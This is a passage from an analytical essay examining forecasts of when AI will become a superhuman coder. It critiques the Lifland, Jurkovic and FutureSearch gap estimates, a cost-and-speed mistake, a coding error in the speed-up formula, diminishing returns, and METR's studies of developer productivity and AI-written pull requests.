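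RE-Bench's pass rate is now 97%, so pass-or-fail scoring can no longer distinguish much between the best systems. METR's newer tests include longer and more open-ended research tasks, and OpenAI tracks how often its agents succeed at its own researchers' work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* comes with a guide to analysing how much automation speeds up progress inside an AI company. This speedup is closer to what the forecasters wanted to know, but analysing it requires the company's internal information, whereas anyone with the tasks and enough computing power can run a benchmark.

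## The gaps between RE-Bench and real engineering work

A system that saturates RE-Bench can rewrite about 250 lines of a small program, with clear instructions and a score to check as it works. An AI company's engineers work on much larger codebases, often without a score. The benchmarks-and-gaps model divides this difference into seven gaps. Lifland's median estimates for the time to cross each gap add up to more than 42 months, compared with a median of 20 months from March 2025 to saturation.

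### The milestones and the estimates

Lifland and Jurkovic attach a milestone to each gap. The forecasters then estimate how many months of progress separate it from the milestone before.

| Gap | What the AI system can do once it has crossed the gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long software projects for AI research, with 80% success, clear instructions and ready-made tests, changing up to 10,000 lines in files totalling up to 20,000 | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
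| Engineering complexity | The same, but changing over 20,000 lines in files totalling over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | The same, without the tests and with only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | The same, on separate projects whose codebases have to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The same, on the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
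| Cost and speed | The same, with 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Everything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

All the figures are in months at the 2024 rate of AI progress. If progress became twice as fast, a six-month gap would take three calendar months to close.

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones. A system that worked well without tests but got lost in large codebases, for example, would not have reached the feedback-loops milestone. Each estimate should therefore cover only the extra time after the previous milestone. Lifland's estimate for parallel projects is so small because he thinks a system that can do very long tasks in large codebases already has most of the skills for handling several connected projects.

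The exception is the time horizon, which keeps growing while the system crosses the other gaps. Lifland and Jurkovic guess that it rises from about a month to about six months over that period.

FutureSearch has the shortest time-horizon gap but by far the longest total. Schwarz traces the difference to four gaps. FutureSearch's estimates exceed the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians by 8 months for engineering complexity, 14 for feedback loops, 7 for cost and speed, and 10 for the "other" gap.

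### Why the sums are too low

The sums in the table are not the models' median totals, which are longer, as with any sum of lognormal delays.

Apart from the time horizon, Lifland's medians add up to 24.5 months. If the lengths of those six gaps were independent, the median total would be a little over 40 months. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that they are correlated, because whatever makes one ability hard to achieve probably makes the others hard too. In each run, the simulation draws a percentile for every gap, and a correlation of 0.7 makes a high percentile for one gap likely to come with high percentiles for the rest. With perfect correlation, all six gaps would be at their medians in the same run, and the median total would be exactly 24.5 months. At 0.7 it is about 30. (These totals are approximate calculations from the published intervals.)

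The correlation has a larger effect on the extremes. The lower ends of Lifland's six intervals add up to only 4.3 months, and the upper ends add up to 151 months. If the gaps were independent, the chance that all six would fall at or below their lower ends would be one in a million. With a correlation of 0.7, it is about one in 70, as is the chance that all six exceed their upper ends. The correlation is one reason the model produces both very early and very late dates.

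The simulation may have used a smaller total for FutureSearch than the 62 months its stated medians add up to. Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians match the geometric means of their intervals, as they should for lognormal distributions. But FutureSearch's interval for feedback loops is 1.7 to 58 months, which has a geometric mean of about 10, while its stated median is 18.3. If the simulation treated FutureSearch's intervals as lognormal too, the six medians it used add up to about 46 months.

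### Working out the time-horizon gap

Lifland and Jurkovic calculate the time-horizon gap from a starting horizon, a required horizon and a doubling time.

Lifland guesses that a system that saturates RE-Bench would complete eight-hour tasks about 60% of the time. METR found that raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the time horizon about fivefold, so he assumes that raising it from 60% to 80% cuts the horizon about 3.5-fold, to roughly two and a half hours. In the model, he uses a range of 0.5 to 15 hours, with a median of 2.7.

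The required horizon ranges from 8 to 1,000 hours. The median is 89 hours, a little over two working weeks, although the milestone refers to tasks of about a month. This is much shorter than Lifland's ten years in the time-horizon-extension model because the later gaps cover most of what the ten years allow for. The models also measure human time differently; Lifland and Jurkovic clarified in December 2025 that the benchmarks-and-gaps model measures tasks by how long top experts take.

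Going from 2.7 hours to 89 hours takes about five doublings (log₂(89/2.7)). Estimates of the doubling time at saturation range from 0.5 to 18 months, with a median of three months. At the median, closing the gap takes about 15 months.

The simulated median is 18 months, three more than the calculation from median inputs. The two don't have to match, but the choice of growth curve doesn't explain the difference. Five doublings take about 12 months if each is 10% shorter than the last and 18 months if each is 10% longer, and Lifland considers shortening more than four times as likely. The difference presumably comes from how the simulation combines the ranges, which Lifland and Jurkovic don't break down. It is small compared with Lifland's 80% interval for this gap, which runs from 2 to 144 months.

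The three-month doubling time is itself a judgement. For March 2025, the same forecasters used 4.5 months, and at that rate the gap would be about 23 months. They shortened it partly because doublings might be faster by the time RE-Bench is saturated. They also thought that a system with the required horizon on METR's tasks would "overshoot" the milestone in some respects, such as coping with worse feedback than it requires. That is a reasonable argument for some reduction, but it doesn't show that the reduction should be one third.

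The estimate of the starting horizon has held up fairly well. Claude Opus 4.6, which passed 97% of its RE-Bench attempts, had an 80% horizon of just over an hour on METR's scale. If that system had saturated RE-Bench, the gap would have been more than six doublings instead of five.

### Large codebases

METR's eight-hour tasks involve changing about 250 lines in files that total about 500. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that both numbers grow in proportion to task length, and a month of work is 20 times as long as eight hours. (That would give 5,000 and 10,000 lines. The milestone has twice as many, a difference of one doubling.)

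From there, the complexity milestone doubles the number of changed lines and makes the surrounding files 25 times as large. Lifland thinks the changed lines matter more, so he treats the combination as a fourfold increase, or two doublings, which would take six months at three months each. He halves this to three months because nothing else about the tasks gets harder at the same time.

Schwarz objects to treating the size of a codebase as another quantity that doubles at regular intervals. FutureSearch thought that a 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line codebase differs in kind from a small change. Companies might have to generate artificial examples of good large changes to train on, which could take a long time to get right. FutureSearch also noted that a system might need to understand a million lines to make its changes, and that fixing a bug in a large program may be harder than writing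 a new program.

METR's finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same code gives FutureSearch some support, because it shows that knowing the codebase matters a great deal, at least for people. AI systems can read code much faster than a new employee can, so the finding doesn't settle how long this gap is. But Lifland's estimate of three months makes little allowance for the possibility that context matters as much for AI systems as it does for people.

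### Work without a score

Feedback loops are the largest source of disagreement. Lifland starts with best-of-k sampling, which depends on having a score, so taking it away shows part of what a lack of feedback costs. His estimate has three factors:

- Taking away best-of-k sampling sets systems back by 1 to 18 months.
- That is only 5 to 50% of the way to work that is very hard to evaluate, so the full setback is 2 to 20 times as large. (The write-up has "2 to 10", but 5% implies 20, and only 20 reproduces his result.)
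- A system that can already do huge coding projects has covered 50 to 90% of the distance, which leaves 10 to 50%.

The geometric means of the ranges are 4.2, 6.3 and 0.22, which multiply to 6 months. If the three factors are independent, the 80% interval is 0.8 to 45 months. Lifland used this interval, which he got by asking OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges.

The calculation is correct, but the ranges are guesses, and Lifland was torn about them. He thought a system that could finish long projects should generalise to vaguer ones, because many steps within a long project lack a ready-made test. But he also wrote that he had repeatedly seen AI systems do surprisingly well on tasks that are easy to check, yet affect real work less than he would have expected.

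Jurkovic thinks best-of-k sampling is worth 4 to 8 months and accounts for about a third of the whole gap, which puts the gap at 12 to 24 months. He expects systems to have covered about half of this already, leaving 6 to 12 months, but his median is only 3. He mentions that training on easily checked tasks may carry over to other work, which would shorten the gap, but he doesn't explain why it should halve even the low end of his calculated range.

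FutureSearch's 18.3-month estimate reflects doubts about that carry-over. Companies train AI systems with feedback from people, from models that imitate people's ratings, or from automatic tests. Schwarz argues that if a task takes a person six months, researchers could hardly spend much less than six months building a system to do it, because producing examples or checking results would take about that long. This is a serious difficulty for training directly on long tasks, but less of one if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones.

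FutureSearch also expects that systems will need to have memory and understand what many colleagues want, because a company's goals change and people often don't state them.

### The mistake in cost and speed

By this point in the sequence, the system can do the work, but only at human cost and speed. Lifland based his estimate for the remaining step on how fast AI gets cheaper. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, had found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. One pair of systems on RE-Bench suggested a factor of 1,000 a year. Lifland concluded that costs would fall 30-fold in 0.35 to 1.5 years. After further adjustments, he widened the range to between 0.1 and 4 years, with a median of 6.9 months.

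He thought that a single 30-fold improvement could meet both requirements. If an agent costs the same per second and finishes a task in a thirtieth of the time, the task also costs a thirtieth as much. But the definition of a superhuman coder requires 30 times as many agents as engineers, and each faster agent costs as much per hour as before, so the same budget would pay for faster agents but not for more of them.

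In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged the mistake and added a corrected calculation. It assumes that speed is worth more than numbers, because one agent working ten times as fast can finish a chain of steps that ten agents can't easily share. They express this by squaring the speed:

equivalent labour = number of agents × speed²

A superhuman coder needs 30 × 30², or 27,000, times the labour of a system at human cost and speed. Over four months, the number of tokens (pieces of text a language model reads and writes) that systems needed on RE-Bench fell to a tenth. This made each agent ten times as fast, which counts as a 100-fold gain because the calculation squares speed. At that rate, a 27,000-fold gain takes about 9 months (4 × log(27,000)/log(100)).

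Epoch's data gives a longer time. In nine months, the price per token falls 30-fold and speed doubles. A company can afford only 15 times as many agents, because each one uses twice as many tokens per second. The gain is 15 × 2², or 60-fold. At that rate, a 27,000-fold gain takes about 22 months.

The corrected estimates are 2 to 15 months longer than Lifland's original median of 6.9 months. Their geometric mean is 14 months, close to the 13.5 months FutureSearch reached by assuming prices would fall more slowly. The time-horizon-extension model's 4-month allowance for cost and speed came from the same 6.9-month median, so it is probably too short as well.

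Jurkovic's estimate also looks low given his reasoning. He thought the first capable systems would need to become 10 to 100 times cheaper and that prices fell about tenfold a year, which implies 12 to 24 months. His median of 6 months allows for the possibility that companies never let their systems become that expensive.

### Messier tasks

One estimate of a gap in months comes from METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues had two contractors and a researcher label the HCAST tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make a task less like a tidy test. Jurkovic then compared success on the messier and cleaner halves of METR's tasks.

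On tasks under an hour, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had the best success rate on messy tasks, about 60%. A version of GPT-4 had passed that level on cleaner tasks 15 months earlier, in November 2023. On tasks over an hour, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) had the best rate on messy tasks, about 10%, a level that a model had passed on cleaner tasks seven months earlier.

Jurkovic gave more weight to the seven-month figure because longer tasks resemble the milestone more closely. But at a 10% success rate, a few tasks could change the lag considerably. Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose the messiness factors partly because these seemed difficult for current systems, which would exaggerate the lag. Messy tasks also tend to be longer, so length may explain some of the lag. The comparison supports a gap of roughly six months to a year for systems of that time, and Lifland and Jurkovic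 recommended that later forecasts make more use of the comparison.

### Code that passes the tests

Comparing automatic tests with human judgement shows more directly what benchmark scores miss. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the developers' tests for that task.

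Its solutions passed all the tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points), about what would be expected from its one-hour horizon. METR's staff then reviewed 15 solutions, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three broke the project's formatting rules, and one didn't do its main job correctly.

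The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took. A tool that leaves these fixes to people can still be useful, but it doesn't qualify as a superhuman coder.

Four solutions is a very small sample, and the reviewers weren't the projects' own maintainers. Both projects have stricter standards than most software projects. METR also used a basic setup that it hadn't optimised much, so better instructions might have removed some of the problems.

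A larger comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had four maintainers from three projects review 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI systems had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much such decisions vary, so METR reported the AI systems' results as a percentage of the human rate.

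After this adjustment, the share of changes that maintainers would accept was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the automatic tests (standard error: 2.7). Maintainers would not have accepted about half the changes that passed. They most often objected to code quality, but they also found changes that didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

The 24-point difference is good evidence that automatic scores exaggerate how much finished work AI systems produce, but it doesn't measure how many months of progress would close the gap. METR stresses that the systems had one attempt and, unlike a human developer, couldn't respond to a reviewer, and that better prompting might solve many of the quality problems. If so, the gap could close quickly. But the tasks were clearly described and the human solutions changed only about 17 lines on average, so the tasks tested little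 of what the feedback-loops and complexity milestones require.

A growing gap would be a bigger problem for the forecast. METR found that acceptance by maintainers was rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the systems that were the best when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to show that the gap was widening. The newest system in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed size since.

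### A whole research project

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave a newer system a harder test. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra credits for running experiments. The original papers' authors graded the results.

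The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, run in OpenAI's agent software, had nearly all the same problems.

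The completed engineering is the more relevant result for a superhuman coder. The definition of a superhuman coder doesn't include deciding what would answer a research question, so an AI system could fail as these agents did and still meet it. But the engineering for two academic papers involves much less code than an AI company's training systems, so the result doesn't show that AI had crossed the complexity gap.

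Some of the failures do bear on coding. The agents sent their drafts to automated reviewers dozens of times and never got a recommendation to accept. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Feedback was evidently not enough to make them recognise that an approach had failed and start again, which an engineer with a vague assignment has to do.

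Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The graders knew they were reading an AI system's work and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers released what they could of the agents' work so that other experts could judge it. Bias could explain a harsh score on a borderline paper, but the agents' own automated reviews never recommended acceptance either.

### Can anyone check the gaps?

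Each milestone describes something an AI system either can or can't do, so the estimates are testable in principle. But no benchmark shows when a system has reached any of the milestones, so nobody can currently tell whether AI has crossed the complexity gap in three months or eleven. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge the lack of benchmarks and expect systems to saturate the current ones long before reaching the milestones, although they think someone might create suitable new ones.

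Adding the gaps also assumes that each one takes extra time. Companies improve many abilities at once, and a system that reaches a one-month horizon might already be good at handling large codebases and vague instructions. Schwarz notes that systems may cross gaps in parallel as well as in sequence. In the crude extreme where only the longest gap counted, the medians would be 18 months for Lifland, 16 for Jurkovic and 18.3 for FutureSearch. Almost all of the disagreement in the totals therefore comes from the estimates for the other gaps.

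The definitions partly address this objection, since an ability that a system already has adds no time to the next gap. Lifland also explicitly allowed for overlap by halving his complexity estimate and assuming that most of the feedback gap would already be closed. Whether he allowed for enough overlap is again a matter of judgement.

Lifland's doubling times are also slightly inconsistent. His complexity estimate uses a doubling time of three months, which is also the median at RE-Bench saturation. But if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the five doublings in the time-horizon gap would shorten the doubling time to 1.8 months before the complexity gap begins. Two doublings would then take 3.4 months instead of 6, and his halved estimate would be 1.7 months instead of 3. This inconsistency makes little difference, but the drop from 4.5 months to 3 before saturation matters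 more, because the simulation applies it even in runs where the doubling time is supposed to be constant.

The hardest problem is that forecasters can only estimate the gaps they think of, and people have often been wrong about which abilities a job requires. Many once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the best chess players, but chess turned out not to require many of the abilities that general intelligence includes. RE-Bench is much closer to real engineering work than chess was, so forecasters can reasonably expect fewer surprises, though there may still be some.

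The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues showed what such a surprise might look like. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent and hours to spare, although their papers fell short of their own standard. They also lost track of explicit instructions about paper length and how to divide their time. None of the named gaps covers managing a budget or remembering instructions for six days. These skills could count as part of the time horizon, but tests lasting a few hours would hardly reveal their absence.

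The "other" gap is meant to cover such things. It makes up 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. Schwarz's leading candidate is communication among the agents working on a project. Doubling Lifland's median for this gap would add only 5.5 months to the sum of his medians, but his interval extends to 30 months. A single missing ability that proved hard to train could take that long by itself.

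## How AI help with research speeds up both forecasts

By Lifland's estimates, the gaps would take about four years in total to close at the 2024 rate of progress. But his median date for a superhuman coder in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, December 2028, is two years after his median date for RE-Bench saturation. The gaps close in half the time because the model assumes that AI systems will increasingly help with the research that improves them. The time-horizon-extension model makes the same assumption.

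### From months of progress to calendar months

Both models first calculate how much progress a company still needs, measured in months at the 2024 rate. They then simulate one day at a time, adding up each day's progress until the sum reaches that amount.

The pace of progress depends on the AI R&D progress multiplier, which measures how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. Jurkovic guessed that chatbots and coding assistants were already making algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster, so the multiplier starts at about 1.1. At the milestone, Lifland's median multiplier is 8.5 (80% interval 2.5 to 40) and Jurkovic's is 5.5 (80% interval 2 to 20).

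Lifland's estimate of 8.5 is well above the 5 in the takeoff forecast he wrote with Kokotajlo. One likely reason is that he expects the first superhuman coder to have the research taste of a researcher at about the 80th percentile, while the takeoff forecast uses the 25th percentile.

The forecasters also had to decide how the multiplier rises between the two points. Lifland and Jurkovic wanted the part above 1 to grow exponentially:

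intended multiplier = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))^x

Here m₀ is the starting multiplier, m₁ is the multiplier at the milestone, and x is the fraction of the required progress already made. But when they wrote the code, they forgot to subtract the 1 and add it back:

coded multiplier = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^x

The two formulas give the same multiplier at the start and at the milestone, but the coded formula gives a higher one everywhere in between. Halfway to the milestone, the intended multiplier is 1.87 and the coded one is 3.06.

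AI progress as a whole speeds up less than this. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. AI help doesn't speed up the half from computing power, so the overall pace is the average of the multiplier and 1.

| Required progress already made | Multiplier, intended | Multiplier, coded | Overall pace, intended | Overall pace, coded |
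|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.83 | 1.15 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 3.06 | 1.43 | 2.03 |
| 75% | 3.55 | 5.10 | 2.27 | 3.05 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 | 4.75 | 4.75 |

Under the intended formula, covering the whole distance takes 65% as long as it would at the 2024 rate. Under the coded formula, it takes 52% as long. The next table applies both formulas to Lifland's median inputs in the time-horizon-extension model.

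| Growth before AI help | Date with no AI help | Date as intended | Date as coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | July 2031 | April 2029 | June 2028 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | July 2028 | April 2027 | November 2026 |

These simplified calculations come close to the model's own results. With median inputs, the original model gives September 2028 for steady doubling and January 2027 for shrinking doublings, according to the AI Futures Project.

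Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the error in December 2025 and estimated that it had made the median about 9 months too early. That fits the table, where the error makes the date 10 months too early with steady doubling and 5 months too early with shrinking doublings. Lowering the multiplier at the milestone from 8.5 to 5 in the coded formula also moves the steady-doubling date 7 months later.

"Steady doubling" is also a misleading name once AI help is included. Under the coded formula, the table shows a doubling taking 4.3 calendar months at the start, 2.2 months halfway and less than one month at the end. titotal complained that the write-up didn't make this clear, and Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed.

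### Running the formula backwards

titotal noticed that something was wrong with the speed-up formula months before the forecasters disclosed the error. Nothing in the formula ties it to 2025, so it should also give sensible answers for earlier years. titotal ran it backwards with Jurkovic's median inputs and found that AI progress in 2022 would have been only about 0.6 times as fast as in 2024.

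On those numbers, AI help made progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was 3 to 30%, for algorithms alone. titotal calculated that the coded formula gives a multiplier of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 only if the multiplier at the milestone is 1.17, which would mean that a superhuman coder hardly speeds up research.

The problem comes from the coding error. A multiplier of 1 means no help from AI, so the multiplier should never fall below 1, but the coded formula approaches zero for earlier dates. The intended formula approaches 1 and gives about 1.01 for 2022. titotal was right that the model's speed-ups didn't fit the past, but the figure of 1.17 isn't evidence against the formula that the forecasters meant to use.

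A commenter on titotal's article proposed a simple fix: split progress into a human part and an AI part, and let only the AI part grow exponentially. Lifland and Jurkovic had intended this. In their reply to titotal, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that they hadn't had time to look closely at this part of the critique and that the effect of the speed-ups seemed intuitively reasonable.

### When companies run short of chips and researchers

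The benchmarks-and-gaps model also includes two slowdowns. Training costs have been rising so fast that Lifland and Jurkovic doubt companies can keep up the pace past 2029 without a superhuman coder. They therefore halve the growth of computing power from then on. They also expect companies' research staff to grow more slowly from about 2028, so they halve the progress that people contribute.

The effect of the second slowdown depends on how people and AI systems work together. Suppose the multiplier is 3. If AI multiplies what people do, halving the human contribution reduces the multiplier to 1.5. If AI systems work separately, only the human share falls, from 1 to 0.5, which reduces the multiplier to 2.5. The forecasters take the geometric mean of the two, which is 1.94. Averaging that with 0.5, for computing power growing at half its old rate, gives an overall pace of 1.22, compared with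 2 before the slowdowns.

Without any AI help, the same slowdowns would cut progress to half the 2024 rate. titotal reports that removing the AI speed-ups from the benchmarks-and-gaps model moves Lifland's median about four years later, to around the end of 2032.

The slowdowns probably explain why the difference is so large. If work on the gaps begins in November 2026 and would take four years at the 2024 rate of progress, it would finish in late 2030. If progress falls to three quarters of that rate in 2028 and half from 2029, it would finish in early 2033. AI help speeds up research, so most of the progress happens before the slowdowns begin.

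In May 2025, Lifland replaced both slowdowns with more detailed schedules for staff and computing power. The staff schedule moved his benchmarks-and-gaps median 4 months later, and the computing power schedule moved it 2 months later. They didn't change his time-horizon-extension median, presumably because that model reaches the milestone earlier.

He also reconsidered the even split between algorithms and computing power. Raising algorithms' share to 55% made his medians 1 to 3 months earlier, since AI help then applied to more of the progress. Treating the share as uncertain made them 2 to 3 months later.

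### When research gets harder

A larger problem was that the first version left out diminishing returns. It effectively assumed that a constant amount of research would keep algorithms improving at a constant percentage rate, so if AI systems permanently doubled research output, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. The AI Futures Project later said it hadn't realised the model assumed this.

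Steady progress in AI has so far taken research effort that roughly tripled every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of algorithmic efficiency, and a typical one is that it triples every year, meaning that a company needs a third as much computing power to train an equally capable system. Over the same period, the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Economists have found a similar pattern in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

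In the May 2025 revision, Lifland assumed that each doubling of total research effort, past and present, produces the same amount of progress. Suppose this total normally doubles every year, and AI systems suddenly double the output of all research from now on. The total then grows twice as fast at first, but the advantage fades:

| Years since AI doubled research output | Pace of progress, first version | Pace of progress, May 2025 assumption |
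|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.07 |

After three years, the first version puts research three years ahead of where it would have been without AI. Under the revised assumption, it is about 11 months ahead and can never get more than a year ahead. (The table is an illustration, not output from the model.)

A speed-up therefore lasts only if AI help keeps growing. It does in both models, so diminishing returns weaken the speed-ups without eliminating them. This change moved Lifland's median 13 months later in the time-horizon-extension model and 8 months later in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, more than any other change in the revision. The effect is probably smaller in the benchmarks-and-gaps model because that model takes the RE-Bench saturation date directly from the forecaster and applies the speed-ups only after that date.

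According to titotal, the revised code still contained the original speed-up equation. Because of this coding error, the later dates from the May 2025 revision were probably still too early.

### How much AI tools help programmers

Lifland and Jurkovic chose the starting multiplier with little data on how much AI was speeding up research. Three months after they published the forecast, METR released a randomised trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39%.

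The trial covered tools from February to June 2025. METR (2026) began a follow-up that August, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the original developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may have put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, which are the kind that would show the largest speed-up.

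The time measurements were also uncertain. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Others did fewer of the tasks on which METR didn't allow AI, and one finished none.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated what the missing tasks and developers might have added and arrived at a speed-up of 20%, using assumptions that deliberately favoured large speed-ups. On this analysis, missing data alone can't easily account for the gap between METR's result and a doubling of speed, although METR cautions that the speed-up could be much higher for the people and tasks it missed.

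Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller amount. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that a 50% gain in productivity might make algorithmic progress only 15% faster. At the same ratio, the original developers' result would make it about 7% faster, which is close to the starting multiplier of 1.1. The new developers' result would make it about 1% faster, which is below Jurkovic's range. But METR's participants maintained open-source software, and researchers at AI companies may use AI tools differently.

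The error in the coded formula also made the forecast look less sensitive to measurements of the starting multiplier than it should have been. Lowering the multiplier from 1.3 to 1.03, the two ends of Jurkovic's range, moves Lifland's steady-doubling date a year later with the intended formula, but only 4 months later with the coded one.

People's own estimates are much higher than METR's measurements. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a figure of about 4 times from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite an eightfold rise between 2024 and mid-2026 in the lines of code engineers merged per day.

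None of these numbers can be used as an estimate of the progress multiplier. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, and the number of lines of code can rise because AI systems write longer code. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of the effects hard to interpret but the upward trend clear. This reading is reasonable, since newer systems are much more capable than the ones METR tested.

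### From faster coding to faster research

The models make a prediction that companies can compare with their own pace of research. On Lifland's median inputs in the time-horizon-extension model, the progress multiplier in July 2026 would be:

| Growth before AI help | Intended formula | Coded formula |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 1.7 | 3.6 |

In its safety assessment of Claude Opus 5, released that month, Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration due to AI. The same was effectively true of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic judged to have comparable research abilities.

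A multiplier of 3.6 would surely count as dramatic, so Anthropic's conclusion is evidence against the fastest of the four cases. The conclusion fits a multiplier of 1.3 well and doesn't rule out 1.7 or 1.8. Anthropic was judging its own system, and a company can't observe how fast its research would have gone without AI. Still, its staff had reported large productivity gains from an earlier system, so the conclusion suggests that much of the gain in individual productivity doesn't lead to faster progress.

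Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI help has become strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. Better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which help researchers find still better algorithms. Whether this feedback loop can sustain an acceleration depends on the product of three quantities:

return to research × research gain from more capable AI × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

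Each quantity is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. From the historical relationship between computing power and this index, they estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points.

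The loop then sustains itself only if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, the 7 points from tripling efficiency make research slightly less than twice as productive. Research effort has to triple for efficiency to keep growing at the same pace, so companies still have to supply the rest with more people and chips.

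The 9% estimate is a rough calculation based on the gains engineers report, so it is too high if they exaggerate. It also depends on an assumed return to research, which could be wrong, since other estimates of algorithmic progress range up to tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues say the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Neither of Lifland and Jurkovic's models requires such an acceleration before the superhuman coder arrives. AI help can bring the date forward while companies keep hiring and buying chips, even if it could not sustain progress without more staff and chips. But the weaker the feedback loop is, the more the forecasts depend on continued growth in staff and chips, and the more a slowdown in that growth around 2028 or 2029 would delay the superhuman coder.

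The speed of progress alone doesn't show how strong the loop is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of the same process, finds that progress can be rapid without a self-sustaining loop, and that a loop can become self-sustaining before anyone sees progress accelerate. In the model, improvements that spread between companies can also sustain a loop across the industry when no single company could sustain one, so measurements inside one company could miss part of the effect.

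Cunningham and colleagues describe another way early speed-ups could mislead. AI systems will probably help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new model designs, which take expensive experiments to test. If training has two stages that use equal computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that stage alone can't make training more than twice as efficient.

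Progress would then speed up briefly and stall until AI systems could also help with the other stage. Lifland and Jurkovic's formula cannot produce such a stall, because the multiplier rises smoothly to the milestone. A company that saw its research speed up quickly in 2026 or 2027 could be on the path they describe, or it could be using up the improvements that are easiest for AI to find.

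## The two forecasts compared with each other and with events

Lifland's medians from the two models were 16 months apart in April 2025 and 13 months apart after he revised them in May. The forecasters disagreed by more than that. The table gives Lifland's and Jurkovic's published medians for the arrival of a superhuman coder, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
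|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon-extension, April 2025 | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Time-horizon-extension, May 2025 | February 2029 (April 2026 to 2052) | – | – |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, May 2025 | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) | – | – |
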